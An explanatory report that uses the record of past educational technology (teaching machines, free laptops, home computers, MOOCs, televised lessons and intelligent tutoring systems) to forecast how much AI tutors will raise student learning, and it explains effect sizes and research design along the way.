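# What past educational technology predicts about the impact of AI tutors

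## What has been promised, and how learning gains are measured

AI tutors are chat or voice programs that help students learn through dialogue, hints or feedback. They run on large language models, the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, so they can respond to a student's own wording, whereas older programs could only mark answers and show prewritten help. Their makers promise every student the benefit of a personal tutor. A school system deciding whether to buy them needs to know how much more its students would learn with them than without them.

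Schools have bought technology on similar promises for about a century, and researchers have tested much of it on students. That record can be a starting point for forecasting the impact of AI tutors. To use it, readers need to know what sellers and inventors promised and how researchers measured learning gains.

### Promises since 1911

Thomas Edison expected film to take over the classroom. In July 1911, according to the interviews collected in Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), he claimed that half an hour of moving pictures could teach children more accurate geography than a teacher could in a month. In a 1913 interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, he said that books would soon be obsolete in public schools and that "our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years." In 1922 he put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about two percent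 and thought film could reach one hundred. By 1925 he conceded that film had so far been used more for entertainment than for teaching, blamed educators for failing to respond, and predicted that textbooks would last only another ten years.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced the comparison with a private tutor. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) described a box that showed one small question at a time through a window. The student wrote an answer on a paper strip and lifted a lever to uncover the correct one, and the machine later repeated any question the student had missed. Skinner called the effect on each student "surprisingly like that of a private tutor". His reasons could also be used to promote an AI tutor: the student is always active, must understand one point before going on to the next, sees only material he or she is ready for, gets hints, and finds out at once whether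 an answer is right. He also wrote, in a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* page, that such machines could teach the same material in half the time with half the effort, and he cited "exploratory research" as evidence.

Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab announced a $100 laptop for the world's schoolchildren in January 2005. At the launch of the prototype that November, he said that the best education might come from "independent interaction and exploration" and that the laptop would open this to all children (MIT News, *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society*). The project, One Laptop per Child, set its target as a number of laptops, which *MIT Professor Touts $100 Laptops at Educational Technology Conference* (Borja, 2006) reported as up to 150 million by 2008.

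Online university courses followed. Sebastian Thrun, founder of the course company Udacity, imagined that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education (*Wired*, quoted in Hack Education, 2013). Coursera, a rival company co-founded by Daphne Koller, had 640,000 students within months of opening. In *What we're learning from online education*, Koller (2012) set as a target the "two sigma" learning gain that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had attributed to tutoring in 1984. Neither the laptops nor the courses came close to fulfilling these hopes.

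Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, introduced an AI tutor called Khanmigo in his 2023 talk *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. He proposed to give every student on the planet a personal tutor and to turn Bloom's problem into a "2 sigma opportunity". Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* repeats the forecast of "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". Three years later, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan acknowledged that students in a Tennessee trial had seldom used the tutor.

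Bloom's figure matters here because it set expectations for both online courses and AI tutors. Judging it takes some vocabulary.

### How researchers measure a gain

In a randomized trial, researchers assign students, classes or schools to a program by chance. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average in ability, motivation and family background, so researchers can credit a later difference in scores to the program. In a quasi-experiment, researchers find a comparable untreated group without random assignment, for example students who narrowly missed an eligibility cutoff. This evidence is weaker because the groups may differ in some way that nobody recorded. Comparing heavy users with light users gives even weaker evidence, because motivated students tend to use everything more.

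Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert the result to a common scale, the effect size:

effect size = (treated mean − comparison mean) / SD

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores spread around their average. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 100 points. If treated students average 510 and comparison students 500, the effect size is 10/100, or 0.10 SD.

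If scores follow a bell curve, readers can also convert an effect size into a change in a student's percentile, the share of comparison students who score lower. They add the effect to the student's starting position, measured in standard deviations (SD) from the mean, and look up the percentile for the result. A median student starts at zero, so an effect of 0.10 SD lifts that student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 2 SD to about the 98th. The same effect moves students who start elsewhere by a different number of percentile points.

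| Effect size | A student at the 50th percentile moves to | A student at the 10th percentile moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52nd | 11th |
| 0.10 SD | 54th | 12th |
| 0.20 SD | 58th | 14th |
| 0.33 SD | 63rd | 17th |
| 1.00 SD | 84th | 39th |
| 2.00 SD | 98th | 76th |

The measured gain also depends on what the comparison students did instead. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) cites a review of college studies of these systems, which are programs that follow a student's work step by step using rules written in advance. Students who used them scored 0.86 SD above students who had received no instruction, 0.37 SD above students in ordinary classes, and 0.25 SD below students with human tutors. In the Tennessee trial, by Khan's account, 14 of the 18 schools already used at least one other online program in their comparison groups, so the trial measured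 what Khan Academy added to a school that already had software. That is the right comparison for a district in that position, but a ministry whose schools have no software would need a different one.

### Bloom's two sigma

In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom, who taught at the University of Chicago, claimed that tutoring raised achievement two standard deviations, or sigmas, above ordinary class teaching. The problem was that no society could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked researchers to look for cheaper methods that were almost as effective.

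Von Hippel (2024) points out in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* that Bloom drew the essay's well-known graph of widely separated bell curves by hand to illustrate the claim, and that it shows no data. Bloom said he had adapted a table in the essay from a summary by the researcher Herbert Walberg, who had put the effect of tutoring at 0.40 SD. Bloom kept that figure but gave it a narrower label, "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and added a new entry for tutoring at the top of the table, at 2.00 SD. The new number came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Their experiments covered a couple of hundred students in total, according to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*.

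Von Hippel read both dissertations expecting little and came away fairly impressed. Anania and Burke had randomly assigned students to ordinary class teaching, class teaching with "mastery learning", or tutoring. Fourth and fifth graders studied probability and eighth graders studied cartography, topics the experimenters chose because the students knew nothing about them. After three weeks, the tutored students did outscore the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations. It is unclear how much of that difference the tutors caused, and whether it would appear on any other test.

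Mastery learning accounts for about half of the tutored students' 2 SD lead over ordinary classes. In mastery learning, students take a quiz at the end of each unit, and those who score below a set mark get corrective help and then a second quiz. The tutored students followed this procedure too, but the ordinary classes never got the second quiz. Bloom wrote that tutored students needed very little corrective work, but Anania's data contradict this. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, and 30 points higher in week three. Classes that had mastery learning without tutors finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes, which leaves 0.9 SD for tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher attribute 1.2 SD to mastery learning and 0.8 to tutoring. They add that neither dissertation tested tutoring without mastery learning, so the experiments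 cannot show what tutoring alone would have achieved.

A stricter standard for tutored students may explain some of the remaining 0.9 SD. The learning scientist Kurt VanLehn, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, reports that tutored students had to score 90 percent before moving on, while the mastery classes needed only 80. He thinks this difference could by itself account for the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel reports the thresholds differently, as 80 percent in Anania's study and 90 in Burke's, so this point remains unsettled. The tutored students also received about an hour more instruction a week, by Burke's estimate, and tutoring replaced their lessons entirely, whereas most school tutoring is in addition to class. VanLehn describes the tutors as undergraduate education majors with a week of training, and in five of the six experiments each tutor taught three students at a time.

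The test also covered exactly what the students had spent three weeks studying. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik in which tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on tests the experimenters had written and by 0.27 SD on standardized tests. The 0.9 SD in the dissertations is therefore about what tutoring usually produces on a narrow test. Nobody has shown that any three-week program can raise scores on a state mathematics exam by two standard deviations.

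Other studies of tutoring have rarely found effects close to two sigma. Of the 65 studies in the 1982 review, published two years before Bloom's essay, only one reported an effect that large, a study with 32 tutored students. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found no effects that large and an average of 0.37 SD. Kulik and Fletcher put the median of five reviews of human tutoring, including the 1982 one, at 0.40 SD. Von Hippel estimates that an intense, well-designed program raises scores on a broad test by about a third of a standard deviation. One such program, run by Saga Education in Chicago high schools, gave pairs of students a trained tutor for 45 minutes a day and raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. An earlier, much looser program in the same city had an effect of 0.06 SD.

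An AI tutor that fully matched a good human tutor would raise learning by about a third of a standard deviation. To deliver a promised gain of two standard deviations, it would have to be about six times as effective as the human tutors it imitates.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

A school can give every student an account, but it cannot be sure that they will log in. Researchers therefore report two different quantities. The effect of assignment, also called intent-to-treat, is the average effect on everyone who was offered the program, including those who never opened it. The effect on users is the estimated effect on those who took the program up because of the offer. The link between them is take-up, the share of students with the offer who use the program at all:

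effect on users = effect of assignment / take-up

The formula comes from averaging the gains of users and non-users. For example, a district might offer an AI tutor to 1,000 students, of whom 400 use it, and find that the 1,000 end up on average 0.06 SD ahead of a comparison group without access. If the other 600 gained nothing, the 400 users account for the entire difference, so their average gain is 0.06/0.40, or 0.15 SD.

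This calculation assumes that the offer did not affect non-users, which may not be true in a real classroom. A teacher whose stronger students are busy with the tutor has more time for the rest, and those students may improve without using the software. If the 600 non-users gained just 0.02 SD in this way, the effect on users falls to 0.12 SD. The calculation also treats a student who logged in once the same as one who practised every week.

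The effect of assignment is usually the better guide for a buyer, since the district pays for all 1,000 accounts and gets the average result. Sellers tend to prefer a larger number, which does not always come from the formula. In the Tennessee trial, the effect of assignment over two years was about 0.06 SD. Khan prefers to start from 0.14 SD, the gain among students who stayed in their school's extra mathematics program for the whole second year. About two in five students left that program during the study, and his argument that they dilute the average is partly reasonable. But they left because their mathematics had improved, which the software may have influenced. Random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike when researchers look only at the students who stayed. The 0.14 is a result for that subgroup, not an estimate of the effect of using an AI tutor.

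### What counts as a large effect

For decades researchers graded effect sizes by a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen had drawn these lines from a handful of laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, and offered them for use only where nothing better was available. In 2020 Matthew Kraft of Brown University supplied something better for schools. Kraft gathered 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials of education programs, from preschool to the end of high school, that had used standardized tests. The median was 0.10 SD, and about one result in four was zero or negative. His benchmarks cut the results into rough thirds:

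- below 0.05 SD is small;
- from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD is medium;
- 0.20 SD or more is large.

Kraft meant these benchmarks as a starting point, to be adjusted for the kind of study. He would call even an effect of 0.10 or 0.15 SD large and impressive if it came from a large trial that published its plan in advance and used a broad test.

He also wanted readers to compare effects with costs, and classed programs under $500 per student as cheap and those at $4,000 or more as expensive. Von Hippel puts the 2024 price of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, at $99 a year and the cost of Saga's human tutoring at $3,500 to $4,300. At those prices, Khanmigo would provide more learning per dollar than Saga's best result even if it raised scores by only 0.05 SD, at least before counting devices, teacher training and the class time students give up.

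In press releases, effects are seldom given in standard deviations (SD) and are instead converted to "months" or "years of learning" by dividing the effect size by the amount students normally gain in a year. Because that normal gain shrinks as children get older, the same effect converts to more learning time in later grades. An effect of 0.10 SD is a tenth of a year's learning in a grade where children gain 1 SD a year, but a quarter of a year's learning by fifth grade, when they gain about 0.40 SD or less. Von Hippel estimates that Bloom's two sigma equals somewhat more than one year of learning in the early grades and about five years in middle and high school.

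A year of learning includes more than a year of schooling, because children also learn at home and mature. Schools account for only about 40 percent of the annual gain, according to the estimates that Kraft cites. On that basis, a fifth grader's schooling contributes roughly 0.16 SD a year, so the gain described as a quarter of a year's learning could also be described as more than half a year's schooling. A trial that pools several grades has no single correct conversion, and results from a test on three weeks of cartography can't be converted at all, because nobody knows how much cartography children learn in a normal year. A buyer who sees such a claim can ask for the effect size in standard deviations, the students' grade and the name of the test.

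## Choosing the comparison: what laptops, home computers and online courses achieved

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how a new project will turn out from the results of similar past projects. The forecaster picks a set of past cases, the reference class, takes their typical result and spread as a starting estimate, and then adjusts for what is special about the new case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the method with a school textbook he had helped to write in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made their estimate, a colleague recalled that about four in ten similar teams had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years.

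The hard part of forecasting the impact of AI tutors is choosing what to compare them with, because different comparisons give very different starting estimates. A forecaster would start with an effect of about a third of a standard deviation if the comparison is good human tutors, but near zero if it is free laptops.

### Four candidate classes

Laptops and home computers resemble AI tutors in how they reach students, although a laptop contains no teaching. A school or government provides access and often leaves students to decide how to use it. Students can use a computer to get help with an essay, but also to play games or, if it runs a chatbot, to have the essay written for them.

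Recorded and online courses do contain teaching. Like an AI tutor, they cost very little to extend to one more student, and most people who take them study alone and by choice. But a recorded lecture can't answer questions, so a student who misunderstands something early on may be lost for the rest of it.

Practice software comes closest to what AI tutors do in schools. It sets problems, marks answers and offers help, often during lessons, and researchers have measured its effect on the exams that schools care about. Its help is prewritten, unlike a chatbot's. But it sets the student's next task, while a student using a chatbot has to think of something to ask.

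Makers of AI tutors prefer to compare them with human tutors. Human tutors hold a conversation and work out why a student went wrong, and language models can now do much of this. Human tutors also turn up at a set time, notice when a student stops trying, and are harder to ignore than software. Trials of human tutoring measure the combined effect of all this, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the conversation.

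### Do AI tutors differ in kind?

A defender of AI tutors can object that none of these comparison classes fits them. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A recorded lecture continues regardless. Practice software marks the answer wrong and shows a useful hint only if its developers anticipated the mistake. A language model can read the working, identify that the student added the numerators and denominators separately, and prompt the student to compare 2/5 with 1/2. It can respond in the same way to an essay on the causes of a war, where nobody could list every possible error in advance. If students learned little from earlier technologies because those technologies could not respond to their thinking, the results are a poor guide to a technology that can. Language models also keep improving, unlike a laptop handed out in 2009.

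The objection is right about the software, but students need more than good software to learn. They have to open the program, use it for schoolwork, and think about its replies instead of copying them. Teachers have to fit it into a full timetable. A tutor that converses well improves the time a student spends working with it, but it doesn't lengthen the school day or make games less attractive. Skinner's machines also responded to every answer. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) argues from the history of online courses that existing institutions absorb new technologies into their own routines, and it names artificial intelligence as a possible next case.

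So the disagreement is about why earlier technologies disappointed. If students used them seriously for schoolwork and still learned little, better responses could be what was missing. But better responses would reach few students if the technologies were seldom used for schoolwork. Several trials of laptops and home computers recorded both how students used the machines and how they scored.

### Laptops in Peru

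In 2009 Peru's government began giving the laptops that Negroponte had promoted to children in rural primary schools, and a random draw decided which schools got them first. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, in *Technology and child development*, compared 318 schools after 15 months. The laptop schools had gone from 0.12 computers per student to 1.18, and their students used computers much more, both in school and at home, but they scored no better in mathematics and language than students in the comparison schools. An earlier version of the study, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), did report some gains in general cognitive skills.

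Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to teach with a new machine. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) therefore followed 531 schools for ten years, and some of their students to university age. Their later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), reports that second-grade national exams from 2009 to 2016 rule out any gain above 0.05 SD, the top of Kraft's "small" range. Students who had received laptops did no better in secondary school and were no more likely to finish it or enroll in university.

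The share of primary students who moved up to the next grade fell by one percentage point. An October 2024 draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, had reported that fewer students completed primary and secondary education. The 2025 version finds no significant effect on completion at either level, so the case for serious harm is weak.

The difference in laptop access between the two groups of schools narrowed over the years. The government began sending some laptops to comparison schools in 2011, and from 2014 the laptop schools had fewer working machines because some broke or went missing. This narrowing could have hidden a benefit, but Cueto and colleagues get the same results from the early years, when the difference was largest.

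Their 2013 survey of 140 schools suggests a more likely explanation. The program was meant to give teachers 40 hours of training, and teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely than others to have had some. Yet they were no more skilled with the machines, and computer use in class rose only a little. Home use of the laptops rose by 20 percentage points. Students became better at operating the program's laptop, slightly better with desktop computers, and no better with the internet. They did not score higher on vocabulary, memory or abstract reasoning, so the cognitive gains from the first trial did not reappear.

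A free-laptop program in India had a better result. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* compares students the program could have reached with others, before and after distribution began in September 2011. Potential exposure to the program raised basic mathematics scores by 2.3 percent of the average score. The gain appeared in 2012 and 2014 but hardly at all in 2013. This is weaker evidence than Peru's randomized trial because the study was a quasi-experiment and its results were uneven, but it is a reason not to assume that free laptops never raise scores.

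### Computers at home

At first, only about 40 percent of students in Peru's laptop program took their laptops home, because some principals and parents feared that nobody would replace a broken one (Fairlie and Robinson 2013, *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*). Programs that give computers directly to families avoid this problem.

Romania's government offered low-income families a 200-euro voucher toward a computer. In 2008 it had money for 35,484 vouchers but 52,212 eligible applicants, so it gave them to the families with the lowest income per person until the money ran out. The cutoff was about $27 per person a month, which no family could have known in advance. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compares families just below the cutoff, who got a voucher, with families just above it, who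 were about equally poor but did not.

Vouchers raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points, and children in winning families used a computer for three to four more hours a week. They scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills, and there were signs of a gain on a test of abstract reasoning. Their school grades in mathematics, English and Romanian were about a third of a standard deviation lower.

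The fall in grades is large, but families reported the grades in interviews, and the researchers interviewed only about half of the applicants on their list. Winners and losers were equally likely to take part, so the missing interviews are less likely to have seriously distorted the result. Grades can also fall because a child hands in less homework, and Malamud and Pop-Eleches found some evidence that winners spent less time on it. Where parents had rules about homework, the harm to grades was smaller and the gain in computer skills remained. Parents who set such rules may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the rules themselves help.

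Romania's education ministry also offered voucher winners 530 free multimedia lessons that followed the national curriculum, and encouraged computer shops to install them at no charge. Among all the families surveyed, 65 percent had games on a home computer, but only about 9 percent had any educational software. Almost one child in five played computer games every day, while fewer than one in a hundred used educational software that often. Better lessons would have made little difference to children who didn't use the ones already available to them.

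Fairlie and Robinson ran a randomized trial in California with 1,123 students, mostly in seventh and eighth grade, who had no computer at home. Half received a refurbished computer in late fall, and the other half got theirs after the school year ended. At the end of the school year, 81 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second reported having a computer. The first group used computers for about 2.5 hours a week more than the second, which used them for 4.2 hours. They reported spending 0.8 more hours on schoolwork and about 1.4 more on games and social networking.

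Grades did not change, and scores on the state tests did not change significantly. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, was −0.15 to 0.05 SD in English and −0.16 to 0.04 SD in mathematics. Fairlie and Robinson conclude that they can exclude even modest effects in either direction, but the evidence for this is stronger for gains than for losses, because a drop of 0.15 SD would be of medium size on Kraft's scale. These estimates also measure the effect of being offered a computer. Since the offer raised ownership by 55 percentage points, the effect of having one could be roughly twice as large, and a gain of up to about 0.09 SD remains possible.

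The California results support the case for AI tutors more than the Romanian results do, because the California students used their computers for schoolwork but got no feedback from them on whether they had understood it. Yet their total homework time did not rise, which suggests that they did the same assignments on a screen instead of on paper. An AI tutor would have to change how students do those assignments, or get them to do more.

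Grades fell in Romania but not in California. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes randomized trials, suggests this may be because home computers were more of a novelty in Romania. If so, any early harm from a new technology might fade as children get used to it.

*Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez, 2014) studied a much larger group of students, using the administrative records of North Carolina's public schools. It compared the same student's scores with and without a computer at home, and compared ZIP codes that got high-speed internet at different times. Fairlie and Robinson list an earlier version of this study among those that found negative effects. Comparing students with themselves accounts for lasting differences between families, but not for changes that happen to coincide with buying a computer, such as a move or a new job, so the California trial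 is the better guide to cause and effect.

### Online courses

Unlike the laptops, massive open online courses (MOOCs) came with lectures by well-known professors and exercises that a computer marked. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente examined every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX, the platform the two universities founded, from its start in 2012 to May 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million learners. Just over half of those who registered for a course never opened it, and few of those who opened it finished.

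| Year | Completion among all who opened a course | Among those who said they intended to finish | Among those who paid for the certificate track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

The low completion rates for all learners overstate the failure, because many people sign up out of curiosity or want only one lecture. The middle column is stronger evidence of failure, because it covers only people who said in a survey that they meant to finish, and fewer than one in five of them did. People who paid finished much more often, but they had chosen to pay, so the figures do not show that charging everyone would have the same effect.

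Learners also seldom came back. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38 percent took another Harvard or MIT course the following year. That share fell to 12 percent for the 2015–16 group, and for the 2016–17 group it was 7 percent in the article's text but 10 percent in its data tables. By late 2018 all the major providers had turned to helping universities sell online master's degrees, which other companies had been doing for two decades.

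Researchers then tried to get more students to finish their courses. Short exercises before a course had worked well in small trials. Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) reports that in one study of 60,000 students, making a long-term plan raised completion by as much as 29 percent among committed students fluent in English. In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020), Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues tested five such exercises at a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 269,169 students in 247 courses to one of the exercises or to none. Some students planned when they would study, some picked a person to hold them accountable, and others wrote about how the course served their values.

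None of the five raised completion overall. Students who made plans were more active for the first few weeks, and then the difference disappeared. Writing about values helped students from less-developed countries in courses where they had been finishing less often than others, but it had the opposite effect in some courses without such a gap. In the second year, the researchers also used machine learning on the first year's data to choose each student's exercise, but this did no better than assigning the exercises at random.

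Students are more likely to finish an online course when their school assigns it. In *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) studied more than 45,000 high school students in Ecuador who took online courses in statistics, languages and entrepreneurship as part of their schoolwork. The average student in the comparison groups completed 23.6 of 27 lessons and spent about 29 hours on the platform. When the government made the program a condition of graduating, 82 percent finished every lesson, compared with 55 percent in an earlier round without that rule. The rounds took place in different regions and at different stages of the pandemic, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Asanov and colleagues conclude that dropout rates in voluntary courses were a poor predictor of how these students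 would behave.

Students could finish the lessons without learning much of the material. The median comparison student answered only 22 to 44 percent of the questions on the subject tests correctly. Offering a lottery ticket for each finished lesson added 76 minutes of study time but did not measurably increase knowledge. Central monitoring did increase it. In randomly chosen schools, ministry staff received weekly progress reports, while in the others only the teachers saw the figures for their own classes. After 11 weeks, students in the centrally monitored schools scored 0.13 SD higher, at a cost of less than 60 cents per student.

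### Televised lessons in Mexico

Broadcast teaching has also had a lasting success in Mexico. Since 1968 the country has run *telesecundarias*, secondary schools where students watch televised lessons and then complete standard assignments. One adult supervises each class, whereas an ordinary secondary school has a separate teacher for each subject.

*The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) estimates that the average student learns significantly more mathematics and Spanish in one year at a telesecundaria than at a traditional school. Students choose which to attend, and some may choose telesecundarias because they expect to do well there, so the estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for this. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola found that telesecundarias raised years of schooling and adult earnings.

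Neither study is a randomized trial, and the two answer different questions. Where a village had no other secondary school, the gain in earnings includes the benefit of having a school at all. Access to a school cannot explain the gains in test scores, because that comparison was with students in ordinary secondary schools. A more likely explanation is that the televised lessons gave every classroom a complete and consistent curriculum, which one adult could supervise without being an expert in every subject. Television is far less responsive than a language model, but it worked where students had to attend, had set work to do, and had someone in the room to make sure they did it.

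### What to expect from access alone

Giving students accounts for an AI tutor without further support resembles the earlier laptop and home-computer programs, but with better software. Those programs affected students' access to computers and how they used them much more than what they learned. Many students will probably try the tutor and get better at using it. For scores on a broad test, a sensible starting estimate is that giving students accounts, whether or not they use them, has an effect close to zero, with a gain above 0.05 SD unlikely. A loss is also possible, as with grades in Romania's home-computer program, especially if the tutor takes time away from homework.

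A forecaster could raise that estimate if there were evidence that students, when left to themselves, regularly use the AI tutor to work through problems they find hard. Praise for its explanations would not be enough, since the children in Romania ignored lessons that their education ministry had commissioned.

The estimate also does not apply to a school that schedules the tutor, assigns the work and has a teacher follow it up. Students in Ecuador finished most of their lessons under these conditions. Cueto and colleagues note that technology has raised achievement in developing countries mainly through structured programs, such as after-school sessions that combine extra teaching time with guided learning. Practice software is the better comparison for an AI tutor used this way.

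## Setting a starting estimate: practice software before language models

Practice software reached classrooms in the late 1960s, in programs that put Skinner's teaching method on a computer. In the 1970s researchers began building intelligent tutoring systems, which follow a student's work step by step. Some studies of these programs suggest that software can nearly match a human tutor, while others find no benefit. A forecaster needs to know why the results differ before averaging them.

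### How an intelligent tutoring system works

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring systems as having two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a problem, and the inner loop responds to each step the student takes in solving it. Simpler practice software has only the outer loop, so it marks the final answer and sets another problem.

The most widely used intelligent tutoring system was Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program that began at Carnegie Mellon University. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes how its developers break algebra into small skills and write each one as a rule. One rule is that to solve aX = b for X, you divide both sides by a. A student who knows this rule and sees 2X = 12 writes X = 6. With a full set of rules, the program can solve every problem it sets, using any method its developers expect students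 to use.

When the student enters a step, the program determines which rules could apply at that point and what each would produce. It accepts the step if it matches one of these results. Otherwise, it flags an error, usually without diagnosing the student's misunderstanding. Students who ask for help get a reminder of the current goal, then general advice on reaching it, and finally the exact step to take. Cognitive Tutor also gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row, according to VanLehn.

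After each step the program updates its estimate of the probability that the student knows the rule. Researchers call this Bayesian knowledge tracing. It uses four numbers for each rule:

- L, the probability that the student already knows the rule;
- S, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong step by a student who knows it;
- G, the probability that a student who does not know it guesses correctly;
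- T, the probability that a student who does not know it learns it from this attempt.

After a correct step, the program first revises its estimate of what the student knew beforehand:

revised L = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The top line is the chance that the student knew the rule and did not slip. The bottom line adds the chance that the student did not know it and guessed. After a wrong step, the formula becomes:

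revised L = L × S / [L × S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In both cases the program then allows for learning during the attempt:

new L = revised L + (1 − revised L)T

An online tutorial, *KT Learning Lab 1*, uses the values L = 0.40, S = 0.30, G = 0.20 and T = 0.10. Suppose the student's first step is correct. The chance of knowing the rule and not slipping is 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28, and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12. The revised estimate is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12), or 0.70. Learning adds 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.03, so the new estimate is 0.73. A wrong step would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to 0.28.

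Cognitive Tutor treats a rule as mastered once the estimate reaches 0.95. With these values, a second correct step raises it to 0.91 and a third to 0.98, so three correct steps in a row are enough. The program picks problems that suit the student's needs, and the student stays in a section of the course until every rule in it counts as mastered. Cognitive Tutor uses the practice itself to decide when a student can move on, whereas Bloom's mastery classes needed a separate quiz.

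Developers estimate the four numbers from the records of earlier students, and Cognitive Tutor then adjusts them for each student's error rate. The model leaves out forgetting, so once a student has learned a rule, it still counts as known months later. A mastery score of 0.95 in October therefore does not mean the student has a 95 percent chance of knowing the rule in a May exam.

Cognitive Tutor came with a full course. Classes typically used the software two days a week and spent the other three on group work and projects. VanLehn describes a study of an earlier geometry version in which students using the software first asked it or a neighbor for help, and teachers spent their time with those who were still stuck.

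### Does conversation add to step-by-step help?

An intelligent tutoring system can only show hints that its developers wrote in advance, whereas an AI tutor writes a reply to the student's own words. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a report on the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, treats prewritten help as the limit that language models remove.

The older design has strengths too. It checks each step against explicit rules, keeps a running estimate of the student's mastery of each skill, and always has a next problem ready. A chatbot has none of this unless its developers add it, so companies often attach AI tutors to existing practice software. In Tennessee, Khan Academy used each student's test results to choose exercises, and the AI tutor was available in a chat window beside them.

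Long before language models, researchers tested whether more conversation makes tutoring more effective. VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that tutoring works better the more often tutor and student interact. The least interactive programs respond only to final answers. Others respond to each step, and some also ask the student to explain the reasoning behind a step, much as an AI tutor might. If the belief is correct, each type should be more effective than the one before it, and human tutors should be the most effective.

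VanLehn's 2011 review did not find this pattern. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, scores rose over no tutoring by 0.31 SD with programs that responded only to answers, 0.76 SD with programs that responded to steps, and 0.79 SD with human tutors. Kulik and Fletcher note that the human figure falls to 0.68 SD without Anania's study, one of the two behind Bloom's two-sigma result. They report only 0.40 SD for programs that discussed the reasoning within a step. VanLehn still concluded that those programs, step-by-step programs and human tutors were about equally effective. In Kulik and Fletcher's own review, the two kinds of program also did about equally well, at 0.63 and 0.60 SD.

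Checking each step instead of only the answer seems to have helped a lot, but conversation within a step added no measurable benefit. A language model may do better than the older dialogue programs, which had only a crude understanding of what students typed. Still, the finding is a reason not to raise a forecast just because a product can hold a conversation.

### What the reviews found

Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports on intelligent tutoring systems and kept the 50 evaluations that met their standards. In 46 of the 50, students who used the software outscored students in ordinary classes. The median effect was 0.66 SD, twice what von Hippel expects from a good human tutoring program.

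The result depended heavily on the type of test. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used a locally made test, often written by the researchers or teachers involved, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used a standardized test. The effect on standardized tests was smaller largely because they cover more than the software teaches. The gap was similar in studies of Cognitive Tutor alone, which averaged 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardized ones.

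The review also left out evaluations in which the software or its installation had largely failed. That is reasonable for researchers testing whether the method can work, but a district's average result includes the schools where the program failed. Kulik and Fletcher examined four of the failed cases separately and found small effects.

The largest effects came from the Digital Tutor, which the US military research agency DARPA developed to train Navy technicians. In one evaluation, sailors who spent eight weeks with it scored 1.97 SD above sailors who had taken a 17-week classroom course. In a later one, students of a 16-week version scored 3.18 SD above those who had taken a 35-week course. The tests included hours of written questions and an oral examination. But the two evaluations covered only 64 people in total, all adults in full-time job training, so they are a poor guide to a seventh-grade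 mathematics class.

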